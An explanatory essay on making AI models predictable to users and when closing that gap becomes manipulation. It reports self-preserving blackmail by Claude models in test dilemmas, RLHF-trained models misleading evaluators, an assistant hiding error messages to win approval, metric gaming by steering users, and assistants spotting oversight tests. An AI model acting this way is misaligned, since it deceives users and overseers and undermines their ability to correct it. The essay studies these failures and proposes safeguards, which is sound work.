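Publishing a specification is also a form of instruction, and a prediction test could show whether it works. Researchers could have half the participants read the relevant part of OpenAI's Model Spec, then ask everyone to predict how several assistants will respond. The test should include assistants with hidden operator instructions, because the document could make predictions about them worse. A shopper who reads that the model is objective by default may become more confident that the shop's assistant is impartial, and overlook that the retailer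 can override the default.

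## Can an assistant be trained to be easier to predict?

A developer can change the assistant to make users' existing beliefs about it more accurate, whereas explanations and lessons leave the assistant as it is. The developer can fit the assistant's behaviour to what users expect, make that behaviour more consistent across settings, or train the assistant to describe itself accurately.

### Accepting a costlier plan

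In explicable planning, an agent may choose a plan that costs more because the observer expects it. A simple version works out a total for every possible plan and picks the lowest:

total = cost of the plan + α × distance from expectation

The distance, described earlier, is 0 when a plan contains exactly the expected actions and 1 when it contains none of them. The number α sets how much efficiency the designer will give up to avoid surprising the observer.

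Suppose the woman buying a vacuum cleaner asks the shop's AI assistant whether a machine can handle dog hair, and she can watch the assistant work. She expects it to open the product page, read the specifications, check the reviews and answer. The table compares three plans that lead to the same correct answer.

| Plan | Cost (seconds) | Distance | Total, α = 2 | Total, α = 10 | Total, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
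| Look up a stored record, answer | 2 | 0.80 | 3.6 | 10 | 18 |
| Open page, read specifications, answer | 4 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Open page, read specifications, check reviews, answer | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With α at 2, the assistant takes the quickest route. At 10 it compromises, and at 20 it takes four times as long as it needs to in order to do what she expected.

Explaining the quick plan could take less time than using the slower one. If the assistant spends one second telling her that it has the specifications on record, the quick plan no longer looks odd, and the total is 3 seconds whatever the value of α. She also needs to hear this only once, whereas the slower plan takes six extra seconds every time. Sreedharan and colleagues devote a chapter of their book to balancing explanations against explicable behaviour. Explicable behaviour is most useful when there is no time to explain,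 as when a robot crosses someone's path.

### Making an agent's goal easier to infer

Planning researchers call behaviour "legible" if an observer can work out the agent's goal from it, but much ordinary behaviour isn't legible. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, showed 200 people recorded paths through a small grid and asked which of two goals each player was heading for. The participants were right 59.37% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

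One likely reason is that players often stray from the shortest path. In a two-player game on a larger grid, a model that assumed people take the shortest path predicted 45% of their moves, while a neural network trained on people's moves predicted 79%. Yu and colleagues used such networks to model what an observer would infer. Their model uses Bayes' rule, like the inverse-planning models described earlier, but takes the probability of each move from how people actually play.

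They then trained agents to be legible. An agent earned the usual reward for reaching its goal, plus a bonus when a model of the observer correctly inferred that goal from its moves. One version of the agent was trained with a model in which observers expect shortest paths, and the other with a model in which they expect the less efficient moves people usually make. People inferred the second agent's goals more accurately.

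Yu and colleagues chart the accuracies but don't state the figures. Both agents had some legibility training, so the comparison shows that a more realistic model of the observer helps, but not how much the training itself adds. Even the more realistic model matched people's answers only 58% of the time in the first experiment.

The researchers measured teamwork with a different agent, which had no bonus for legibility. They trained it with simulated partners that inferred its goal from its moves and adjusted their own. In the game, a person and an agent scored only if they reached matching goals without colliding, and they couldn't communicate. Two hundred people each played 30 games with one of three agents. Teams scored significantly more with the agent trained this way than with one that modelled only how people move (p = 0.0014).

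In one layout, the agent moved up at the start, which signalled that it was heading for the star, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. An agent that had trained only with copies of itself moved down, which signalled nothing, and 5 of 13 people matched its goal.

Simulations show what this approach can cost. The table gives average joint rewards with two kinds of simulated partner.

| Simulated partner | Agent trained with copies of itself | Agent that models people's moves | Agent that also models their beliefs |
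|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the agent's goal | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Infers the agent's goal | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Modelling beliefs added 0.11 when the partner was paying attention but subtracted about 0.06 when the partner wasn't, because an agent that models beliefs relies on people to read its signals.

A grid game is very different from a chat assistant. The players could see every possible goal and every move, and both sides earned the same reward. A shopper has no list of the assistant's possible aims, and the retailer may profit if she misjudges them. The retailer would therefore have to pay for training that made its own influence obvious. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes people's behaviour and beliefs stay the same, whereas a regular customer's beliefs will probably change.

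### Making behaviour consistent

Users learn about an assistant in some settings and rely on it in others. Suppose a shop's assistant mentions a product's known faults in 90% of chats, but only 50% of the time when it places orders for customers. A customer who has learned the chat figure and assumes it holds everywhere is wrong about the order figure by 40 percentage points. If the developer raises the order figure to 85%, her error falls to 5 points without her learning anything new. But if the developer tests and improves only the chats, and the chat figure rises to 98%, her error may grow to 48 points.

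Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the models had no tools to act with, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). When researchers tested the models in fictional dilemmas where they could take actions, the models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues think the models had not learned how to behave in such situations and fell back on patterns from pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs.

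The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4, one of these models. The table shows how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests. The amount of training text is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
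| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Good examples alone did little, even though they closely resembled the tests, but examples that also gave good reasons did much more. Conversations in which the AI advised users worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas similar to the tests, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user, not the AI, had to decide what to do. Users need this kind of consistency, because someone who has heard an assistant advise against blackmail will presumably expect it not to blackmail anyone itself.

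The model trained on the advice also did better overall on a separate automated assessment than the models trained on similar dilemmas. Anthropic had trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the tests. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. An overseer who had seen only the blackmail test would have been too optimistic about how Sonnet 4.5 would behave elsewhere.

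An assistant's name can also affect how it behaves. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. Retailers often give their assistants other names, so a customer who knows Claude well may be less able to predict a shop's assistant that runs on it. Newer models may not have this problem, and the test involved sabotaging research, not selling products.

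Evidence on how far such training carries over is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both could be right, since it may be easier to fix a well-defined problem than to give a model a consistent character.

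Training for one value can also change how a model acts on others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models on single values from Anthropic's constitution and tested them on 66. They measured each side effect as a share of the possible change:

side effect = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate), if the rate rises

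side effect = (new rate − old rate) / old rate, if the rate falls

Suppose a model acts on fairness 40% of the time, and training it to be honest raises this to 70%. The side effect is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. If the rate falls to 20% instead, the side effect is −0.5.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these side effects. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activity when it applied each value worked better, with a correlation of 0.45, but this was still well below the ceiling of 0.89. A developer therefore can't assume that values that sound alike will change together. People who read the descriptions might predict the side effects better than the automatic text comparison did, but the study didn't test this.

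Two assistants can also behave alike in familiar situations and differently in new ones. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification before giving them the usual training on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described. A user who had seen only the behaviour in the examples could not tell the two models apart.

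None of these experiments asked users to predict anything, so they don't show how much consistency would reduce the behaviour gap. Consistency also isn't always an improvement. If an assistant recommends the house brand 60% of the time, apparently at random, a developer could make it perfectly predictable by having it recommend the house brand every time.

### Training an assistant to describe itself

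If an assistant could describe its own behavior accurately, users would not have to learn its habits by experience. Researchers can score such descriptions by their counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, the assistant's answer and its explanation, and then predicts how the assistant would answer a changed version of the question. The researcher then gives the assistant the changed question and checks the prediction.

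Suppose the shop's assistant recommends the house-brand vacuum cleaner and explains that its brush is best for dog hair. A reader might predict a different recommendation for a customer without a dog. If the assistant recommends the same machine to that customer, the explanation has misled the reader, even if it sounded sensible. The reader would have predicted correctly if the assistant had said, "The shop asks me to put its own brand first where it is suitable."

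Readers may also guess correctly without any help, so researchers need a comparison:

gain = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

If readers get 12 of 20 changed questions right without the explanation and 15 right with it, the gain is 0.15. To train for this, a developer could have the assistant write several explanations of each answer and reward those with the largest gains.

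An advantage of this score is that it doesn't depend on the assistant's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may leave out more of what matters. An explanation that leaves out something important should still fail the test, as long as the changed questions cover it. If every changed question is about pets, an explanation about dog hair may score well even though it omits the shop's profit.

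An assistant can also raise its score by changing its answers to fit its explanations. Similarly, training models to predict themselves changed their behaviour in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments. Such a change may be welcome, because if the assistant says it takes the dog into account and training makes this true, the customer gets a better explanation and a better recommendation. But the assistant could also become cruder so that its behaviour is easier to explain.

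Researchers have trained models to explain themselves, but in *Would this change your answer?*, other language models read the explanations. In the experiment where 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers, GPT-4 had no special training for the task. Neither experiment shows whether this kind of training helps people predict a model's answers.

People could act as the readers, but they are slow and would need to be paid. If a developer tested 10,000 explanations, with ten predictions made using each explanation and ten made without it, one round would cost $20,000 at 10 cents per prediction. Training may need many rounds. The developer could instead collect people's predictions once and train a model to imitate them, as Vafa and colleagues did with BERT. It would then need to test the finished assistant with new people, because the assistant might have learned to exploit the imitation model's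 mistakes.

Another difficulty is what the assistant takes "you" to mean. Kutasov and colleagues found that after training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore describe the character its developer intended more accurately than it describes itself.

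The same experiments suggest that teaching a model a description of its behaviour can bring that behaviour closer to the description. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less often. But later training improved the models' recall without improving their answers to open-ended questions about their values, so recalling a description well doesn't guarantee behaviour that matches it.

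### What assistants assume about users

An assistant's behaviour also depends on what it assumes the user wants, and that assumption can be wrong. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked language models to describe the most likely mental models of people who had written various messages. When the messages asked for personal advice or described a conflict, the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions was "seeking validation". The researchers use "assumptions" as shorthand and don't claim that the models have beliefs.

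To test whether these assumptions affect behaviour, they found patterns of internal activity in two Llama models that went with each assumption, and strengthened or weakened those patterns while the models answered. Weakening the assumption that the user wants emotional support, for example, generally made the answers less validating. This method lowered an automatic quality score by at most about 10%, compared with more than 50% when they acted on sycophancy directly. The effects on false factual claims were small.

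Strengthening the assumption that the user wants objectivity made answers more evasive, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A developer therefore can't rely on an assumption to make answers franker just because it sounds sensible.

The researchers also compared what people expect from AI and from one another. One group imagined putting each question to an AI system and chose whether they would mainly expect information, reassurance or sympathy. Another group said which of these the person asking was mainly seeking from other people. The table shows how often each group chose reassurance or sympathy.

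| Questions | From people | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts asking "am I in the wrong?" | 68% | 54% |
| Questions written to seek validation implicitly | 94% | 58% |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that models learn from conversations between people and so don't adjust for what people expect of AI. They didn't test this by changing the training data. Their comparison also mixes expecting with wanting, because one group said what they would expect to receive and the other said what the writer was seeking. A further experiment avoided this by asking both groups what the writer wanted, and also found that people look to AI more than to one another for information and practical help.

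Correcting the assistant's assumptions could therefore reduce flattery and bring its behaviour closer to what users expect. But people still chose reassurance or sympathy in more than half of their answers about AI, so an assistant that never offered either would surprise many of them.

### When users expect something worse

Training an assistant to match people's expectations can also make it worse. In the mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones. To close the gap, a developer would have to make it solve about 8 more in every 100 of the easiest problems and fail about 17 more in every 100 of the hardest. Both changes would count as progress under the formula, even though failing more hard problems wouldn't help anyone.

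Users may also expect an assistant to flatter them. Suppose a user thinks there is a 70% chance that an assistant will take her side in a dispute where she is in the wrong, but an honest assistant would do so 20% of the time. The developer could close the 50-point gap by making the assistant agree with her more often, and she might well be pleased.

These examples are good reasons not to use the gap as a general training target, but a developer can still change the assistant's behaviour where users expect something better than they get. Where users expect something worse, the developer can correct their beliefs instead. For example, the parenting chatbot Dewey should stop making the strange mistakes that put parents off, while ChatGPT's developer should preserve its ability to solve hard problems and tell people about it.

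This rule requires someone to decide what counts as better, and the people involved may disagree. The shopper expects an impartial recommendation, which would serve her better than one that favours the house brand, but it would cost the retailer money. Measuring the gap can't settle whose interests should count. Rewarding an assistant directly for a small gap is also risky, because it could earn that reward by changing what users believe.

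Users' expectations also differ, so no single policy can match them all. A developer could have the assistant adapt to each user's forecast, rather than to what each user probably wants, as LENS does. This might make every user's behaviour gap small, but users who expected bias would get more of it, and a friend's experience with the assistant would be a poor guide to one's own.

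## When does closing the gap become manipulation?

An assistant rewarded for a small behaviour gap can earn that reward without users learning anything useful. Suppose a retailer's assistant puts the house brand first in 60% of its answers about vacuum cleaners, while customers expect 20%. When customers ask about deliveries, it always links to the tracking page, and they expect this 95% of the time. If half the questions are about vacuum cleaners and half about deliveries, the average error is 0.225. The assistant could reduce it in at least four ways:

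- It could correct the belief by telling customers how often it puts the house brand first.
- It could change its behaviour and put the house brand first only 20% of the time.
- It could steer the questions. If it ended its answers with suggestions about deliveries, and delivery questions grew to 90% of the total, the average error would fall to 0.085. Customers would know no more about its vacuum-cleaner recommendations than before.
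- It could offer a simple picture that suits the test. If it told customers "I put our own brand first 60% of the time", they would get the overall rate exactly right. They could still be badly wrong about particular machines, because an average can hide such errors.

The assistant can learn this steering without anyone planning it, because training strengthens whatever raises the reward. If the retailer also rewards sales, the assistant may lose less reward by suggesting a question about deliveries than by admitting a bias or giving it up. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar incentive in recommender systems, which may gain by making their users more predictable.

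Correcting a belief can also be harmless and useful. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) describes an agent that learns a card-sorting rule from a human teacher and watches for signs that the teacher is wrong about what it knows. If it finds one, it tells the teacher, for example, that the rule might still concern the cards' fill and not their shape. The teacher can then give a better lesson, which helps them both.

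### Rewards for approval

Most assistants learn from people's approval, and approval depends on how good the work looks. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when evaluators see only part of an assistant's work. Their definitions imply that:

how good the work looks = how good it is + overestimation − underestimation

The assistant can therefore gain approval by doing better work, by making evaluators overestimate its work, or by correcting their underestimates, but not by correcting their overestimates.

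In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose a visible failure scores -5 points and a hidden one scores -8, because the user doesn't find out until later. Never trying to install the software scores 0. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so the expected score is only -0.8. Hiding failures will look better than showing them unless the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/8, or 62.5%.

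Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the assistant looks better than it would under the best policy and evaluators overestimate it more. They also define overjustification, in which evaluators underestimate the assistant less but the real outcome is worse. They compare this to a student who spends a whole hour with a supervisor going over last week's work. The supervisor's beliefs become more accurate, but the meeting is less useful because it leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

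They prove that at least one of these problems must arise if two conditions hold. What the evaluator sees must be fully determined by what happened, and the policy that looks best must look better than the one that is actually best. The proof doesn't establish how often real training meets these conditions.

### Has feedback training misled evaluators?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for deceptive inflation in practice. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's judgements described earlier, to train small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, they tried two training signals, one based on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots. Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for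 each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. With the signal based on similar answers, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence from the stories and wrote programs that were harder to read.

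There are serious doubts about how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut the stories from several thousand tokens to 482. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The network that scored the answers during training was never given the stories, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it, and the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

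When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original set-up, accuracy had fallen slightly while the training score rose. That pattern was also absent when they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, although that model learned very little. They reran only the version with general preferences and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

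Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that training software commonly shortens texts, and that they had withheld the stories from the scoring network to imitate judges who lack time to check. They stand by their conclusion. Their experiment is reasonable evidence of what can happen when nobody checks the answers against the facts, but weak evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people, particularly with today's models.

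Both sides accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues add that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update illustrates. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term. The hidden incentives were part of the experiment, so the result shows what such agents can do but not that feedback training produces them.

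A theoretical result suggests that making assistants more capable won't be enough to solve the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every "robustly capable" agent, roughly one that keeps scoring well when conditions change, will say what the evaluator would believe, whether or not it is true. For example, if evaluators always mistook a house-brand recommendation with three links for an impartial one, such an agent would learn to call it impartial, and an evaluator who compared that description with her own belief would find no gap.

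### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

If researchers know what an evaluator believed, they can interpret her feedback better. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) begins with an early experiment in which an AI system learned to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watched on video, and sometimes the hand looked as if it were holding the ball when it had only moved in front of it. They approved, which rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré propose treating the approval as feedback on what the evaluators believed had happened. It would then be evidence that people like it when the hand grasps the ball.

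Their method describes behaviour by its features, such as "grasps the ball":

value of what happened = Σ (how much of each feature was present) × (how much the person values it)

feedback = Σ (how much of each feature the person believed was present) × (how much the person values it)

If researchers know the feedback and the beliefs, they can try to work out the values and then apply those values to what really happened. In one of the paper's examples, a child named Alice scores four stories.

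| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In Story 2, one unit of non-linear plot and one of moral lessons are together worth 1 to Alice. In Story 4, three units of plot and two of moral lessons are worth 4, so plot must be worth 2 and moral lessons −1. The other two stories then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four scores are enough to predict how much she would like any other story, as long as these are the only features she cares about.

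The method works if the features of everything the AI could do are weighted sums of the features the person believed were present in the examples. Without other information about the person's values, this condition is also necessary. In particular, the person must sometimes believe she sees each bad feature that can occur. Suppose an evaluator never notices security flaws in code. Her scores would be the same whether she hated or loved such flaws, so a system that learned from those scores could reward them. Adding one example in which she spots a flaw solves the problem, even if she misses others, provided the researchers know which ones she missed.

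A customer's thumbs-up for the shop's assistant may therefore be approval of the impartial advice she thinks she received, and it would be a mistake to treat it as approval of favouritism. But if every customer always assumed the advice was impartial, their ratings could never show how they feel about favouritism. The retailer would need ratings of some answers that customers believed were biased, whether or not they were. Prediction tests and questions about the assistant's aims could help the retailer find out what customers believed.

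Lang and Forré haven't tested this theory with real evaluators. They suggest using a language model to represent people's beliefs, for example by prompting it to think like a typical evaluator, or by using an earlier version that may have the same blind spots as people. They call this part of the proposal speculative. Lang and colleagues had earlier tested a related idea in four simulated cases. Ordinary feedback training produced the best policy in none of them, while taking the evaluator's beliefs into account produced it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. In the fourth case, the assistant still learned to hide errors.

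Developers can also misuse knowledge of what evaluators overlook. A developer who can predict which faults customers will miss can give less weight to customer approval when checking for those faults, or can leave them unfixed.

### One chatbot, three descriptions

People's beliefs about an assistant's motives can change even when the assistant doesn't. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) told each participant, at random, that a mental-health chatbot cared about their well-being, had no motives, or was manipulative. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the 310 participants then talked to it for about half an hour. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, and the other half a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

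MIT News reports that 88% of those told the chatbot was caring believed the description, compared with 79% of those told it had no motives and only 44% of those told it was manipulative. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports that 24% of this last group perceived the chatbot as malicious. The 44% and 24% figures may come from different questions. By either figure, most people who were explicitly warned about the chatbot's motives didn't believe the warning.

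People who had been told that the chatbot cared also rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. A developer could therefore change users' beliefs and improve their experience with a one-sentence introduction, without improving the assistant. The experiment recorded people's ratings and the tone of their conversations, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot helped them more.

The description also affected what the chatbot said. People who believed it cared wrote to it more warmly, and it answered more warmly, while those who thought it manipulative had increasingly negative conversations. Scientific American reports that this feedback loop appeared with GPT-3 but not with ELIZA. The policy was the same for everyone, but users' messages created different situations.

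This complicates measuring the gap. Someone who expects warm replies from a "caring" chatbot may get them partly because she expects them, which shrinks her behaviour gap. But her accurate forecast is not evidence that the chatbot's objective is to look after her, since the same introduction could make a chatbot designed to sell subscriptions seem caring. To isolate the description's effect on people's predictions, researchers could have them predict the chatbot's replies to a fixed set of messages that other people wrote.

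### What counts as manipulation?

Carroll and colleagues compare definitions of manipulation by AI systems using four concepts:

- A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training.
- It has intent if its behaviour looks like reasoning or planning towards some result. This doesn't require a human-like mind, but it excludes influence by accident.
- Its influence is covert to the extent that people don't know how it is trying to change them.
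- It causes harm if people end up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

Incentives, intent, covertness and harm each have problems as a test for manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. Asking people whether they noticed an influence may prompt them to say yes, and measuring harm requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They consider influence that people know about to be persuasion if people accept it and coercion if people don't.

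*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines manipulation more narrowly, as an AI system covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that person. It measures manipulation by how far people's beliefs shift.

In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), Tathagata Chakraborti and Subbarao Kambhampati asked whether an agent may mislead a person for a good cause. In model reconciliation, the agent looks for true corrections that make its plan look sensible. The same kind of search could find false corrections that are shorter or that lead the team to a better result. This could happen without malice, since the agent and the person may share a goal. The two researchers compare the question with what doctors may tell patients or withhold from them, and they leave much of it open. In their account, the purpose of the influence, its secrecy and the relationship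 between the two parties all matter.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was a draft, proposes judging "purposefully" by a system's incentives, intent and covertness. It warns that covertness is a useful sign of manipulation but can mislead regulators who rely on it alone.

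### Three difficult cases

**An explanation can be true but selective.** The woman buying a vacuum cleaner asks why the assistant recommends the house-brand machine. It replies, truthfully, that the brush works well on dog hair, but it doesn't mention the retailer's instruction or a rival machine with a better brush.

True statements can mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a friend about recent plane crashes to keep the friend from flying. But leaving things out isn't always wrong. The card-sorting agent said only what its teacher needed, and a complete explanation of a recommendation would be unreadable. The shop's omission is suspect because the missing facts could change the customer's decision and the retailer gains if she doesn't know them. A researcher could test for intent by removing the retailer's instruction and asking again. If the assistant now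 mentions the better brush, it was leaving the brush out to serve the retailer.

The AI Act would probably not cover this case, because paying somewhat too much for a vacuum cleaner is unlikely to count as significant harm. It could cover the same technique if the assistant were recommending a loan.

A mental-health chatbot tells a lonely user, "I care about how you're doing." Its developer might defend the statement as a simple way to say that the chatbot will respond supportively. The statement may help her predict the chatbot's replies, and it may make her feel better.

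This might not be manipulation under a definition that requires harm, but under one based on covert influence, it depends on why the chatbot says it. If the developer trained it to say so because users then return more often, the comfort serves an aim she can't see. The comparison with doctors doesn't settle this either, because a doctor has professional duties to a patient that a subscription service may not have. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that therapy chatbots become more capable of manipulation as they become more human-like, because users trust them more with personal decisions. So a sentence that makes her conversations more pleasant could harm her later if the chatbot gives her bad advice.

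**Behaviour changed to suit a false belief.** The shopper believes the assistant bases its recommendations on customer reviews, but it doesn't use them. The developer has the assistant open the reviews page where she can see, and it makes the same recommendation as before. Her prediction that it would open the reviews is now correct, so her behaviour gap has closed.

The assistant hasn't said anything false, and her belief hasn't changed. A test for changes in belief would therefore detect nothing, even though the display sustains her false belief. The incentive is clear if the developer rewards a small gap, and the influence is covert because she doesn't know that the reviews make no difference. Any harm depends on whether she would have checked the reviews herself. Opening the page would be acceptable if the assistant then used what it read.

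These cases support a test of informed acceptance, meaning whether the user would accept the method if she knew how it worked and whom it served. The shopper could reasonably accept a short explanation, but probably not one designed to keep her from finding a better machine. Informed acceptance is different from whether the influence still works once people know about it. In the bookshop experiment, more than half of those warned about the persuasion still chose a sponsored book, but this doesn't show that they approved of the method.

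### Safeguards

**An overseer should score users' beliefs against independently measured behaviour**, comparing their predictions with repeated runs of the assistant and never treating the assistant's account of itself as the correct answer. This catches an assistant that tells customers it puts the house brand first 20% of the time when the true figure is 60%. It doesn't catch an assistant that opens the reviews page but doesn't use the reviews, because it really does open the page. It can also fail if the assistant recognises the overseer's runs as tests and behaves differently in them.

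**The overseer should use held-out situations that other people choose.** If the overseer fixes the test at half vacuum cleaners and half deliveries, steering customers towards deliveries no longer improves the score, which stays at 0.225. The test should also include cases that the assistant's explanations haven't covered. For example, to show that the assistant doesn't use reviews, the overseer could ask customers what it would recommend if the house-brand machine had terrible reviews. They would predict a different machine, but the assistant would still recommend the house-brand one.

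The people who choose the situations need to be independent of the retailer and the developer, because either could leave out the awkward ones. They also need to replace the questions regularly, or the developer could teach customers the answers without improving their understanding of anything else.

**The gap should not be part of the assistant's reward.** Carroll and colleagues describe how researchers can draw a training set-up as a diagram of causes and effects. The assistant has an incentive to control users' beliefs if a path runs from its actions, through those beliefs, to its reward. Leaving the gap out of the reward removes one such path. Another remains if the assistant is trained on users' approval, which also depends on their beliefs.

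The developer can try to block that path as well, either by penalising influence heavily or by training the assistant as if its answers had no effect on certain parts of a person's state, such as beliefs or moods. Researchers call these parts the "delicate state". Neither method can be applied to every belief, because an assistant that never changed what people believe could not teach mathematics or explain a recommendation. The developer would have to decide which beliefs the assistant may influence, and people will disagree about that.

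A developer can also bring the incentive back by how it chooses which version to release. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of an assistant without rewarding a small gap, then releases the version with the smallest gap. If one version happens to steer customers towards easy questions, it may well be the one released. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated rounds of training and adjustment can have this effect in recommender systems. It is therefore safer to use the gap to decide what to investigate than to decide which version to release.

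**Researchers can ask whether users endorse the change once they know how it was made.** Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people, after a change in themselves, whether they approve of it. For the caring chatbot, a researcher could explain to users that the introduction was chosen to improve their ratings, then ask whether they would have wanted it. Researchers came close to this in the bookshop experiment's debriefing, but they asked people whether they still wanted the book, not whether they accepted how the chatbot had recommended it.

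Endorsement can be misleading, because someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may approve of whatever made her depend on it. People may also reject a method because the researcher calls it "manipulation". Researchers could describe the method neutrally to a second group who have never used the chatbot, and ask whether they would agree to it in advance. If those people refuse and current users approve, the approval may be a result of the influence.

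Evaluations should count how often an assistant tells users unfavourable truths about itself, because an assistant trained for approval has a reason to correct users who underrate it and leave alone those who overrate it. Suppose customers hold 100 mistaken beliefs about an assistant, each off by 0.2, and half make it look better than it is while the other half make it look worse. The assistant corrects 45 of the beliefs that make it look worse but only 5 of those that make it look better.

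| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that make the assistant look better than it is | 50 | 45 |
| Beliefs that make it look worse than it is | 50 | 5 |
| Average size of error | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average error in the assistant's favour | 0 | 0.08 |

The gap has halved, and everything the assistant said was true. But customers' errors, which used to cancel out, now strongly favour the assistant. An overseer would need to report both averages to see this, because the size of the error alone would look like a success.

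An assistant could easily satisfy a simple count of truths with trivial admissions, such as "I can make mistakes", which may even make it seem more honest. The overseer should therefore weight each truth by how much it could affect the user's decision. For the woman buying a vacuum cleaner, the retailer's instruction would get far more weight than a general warning about errors.
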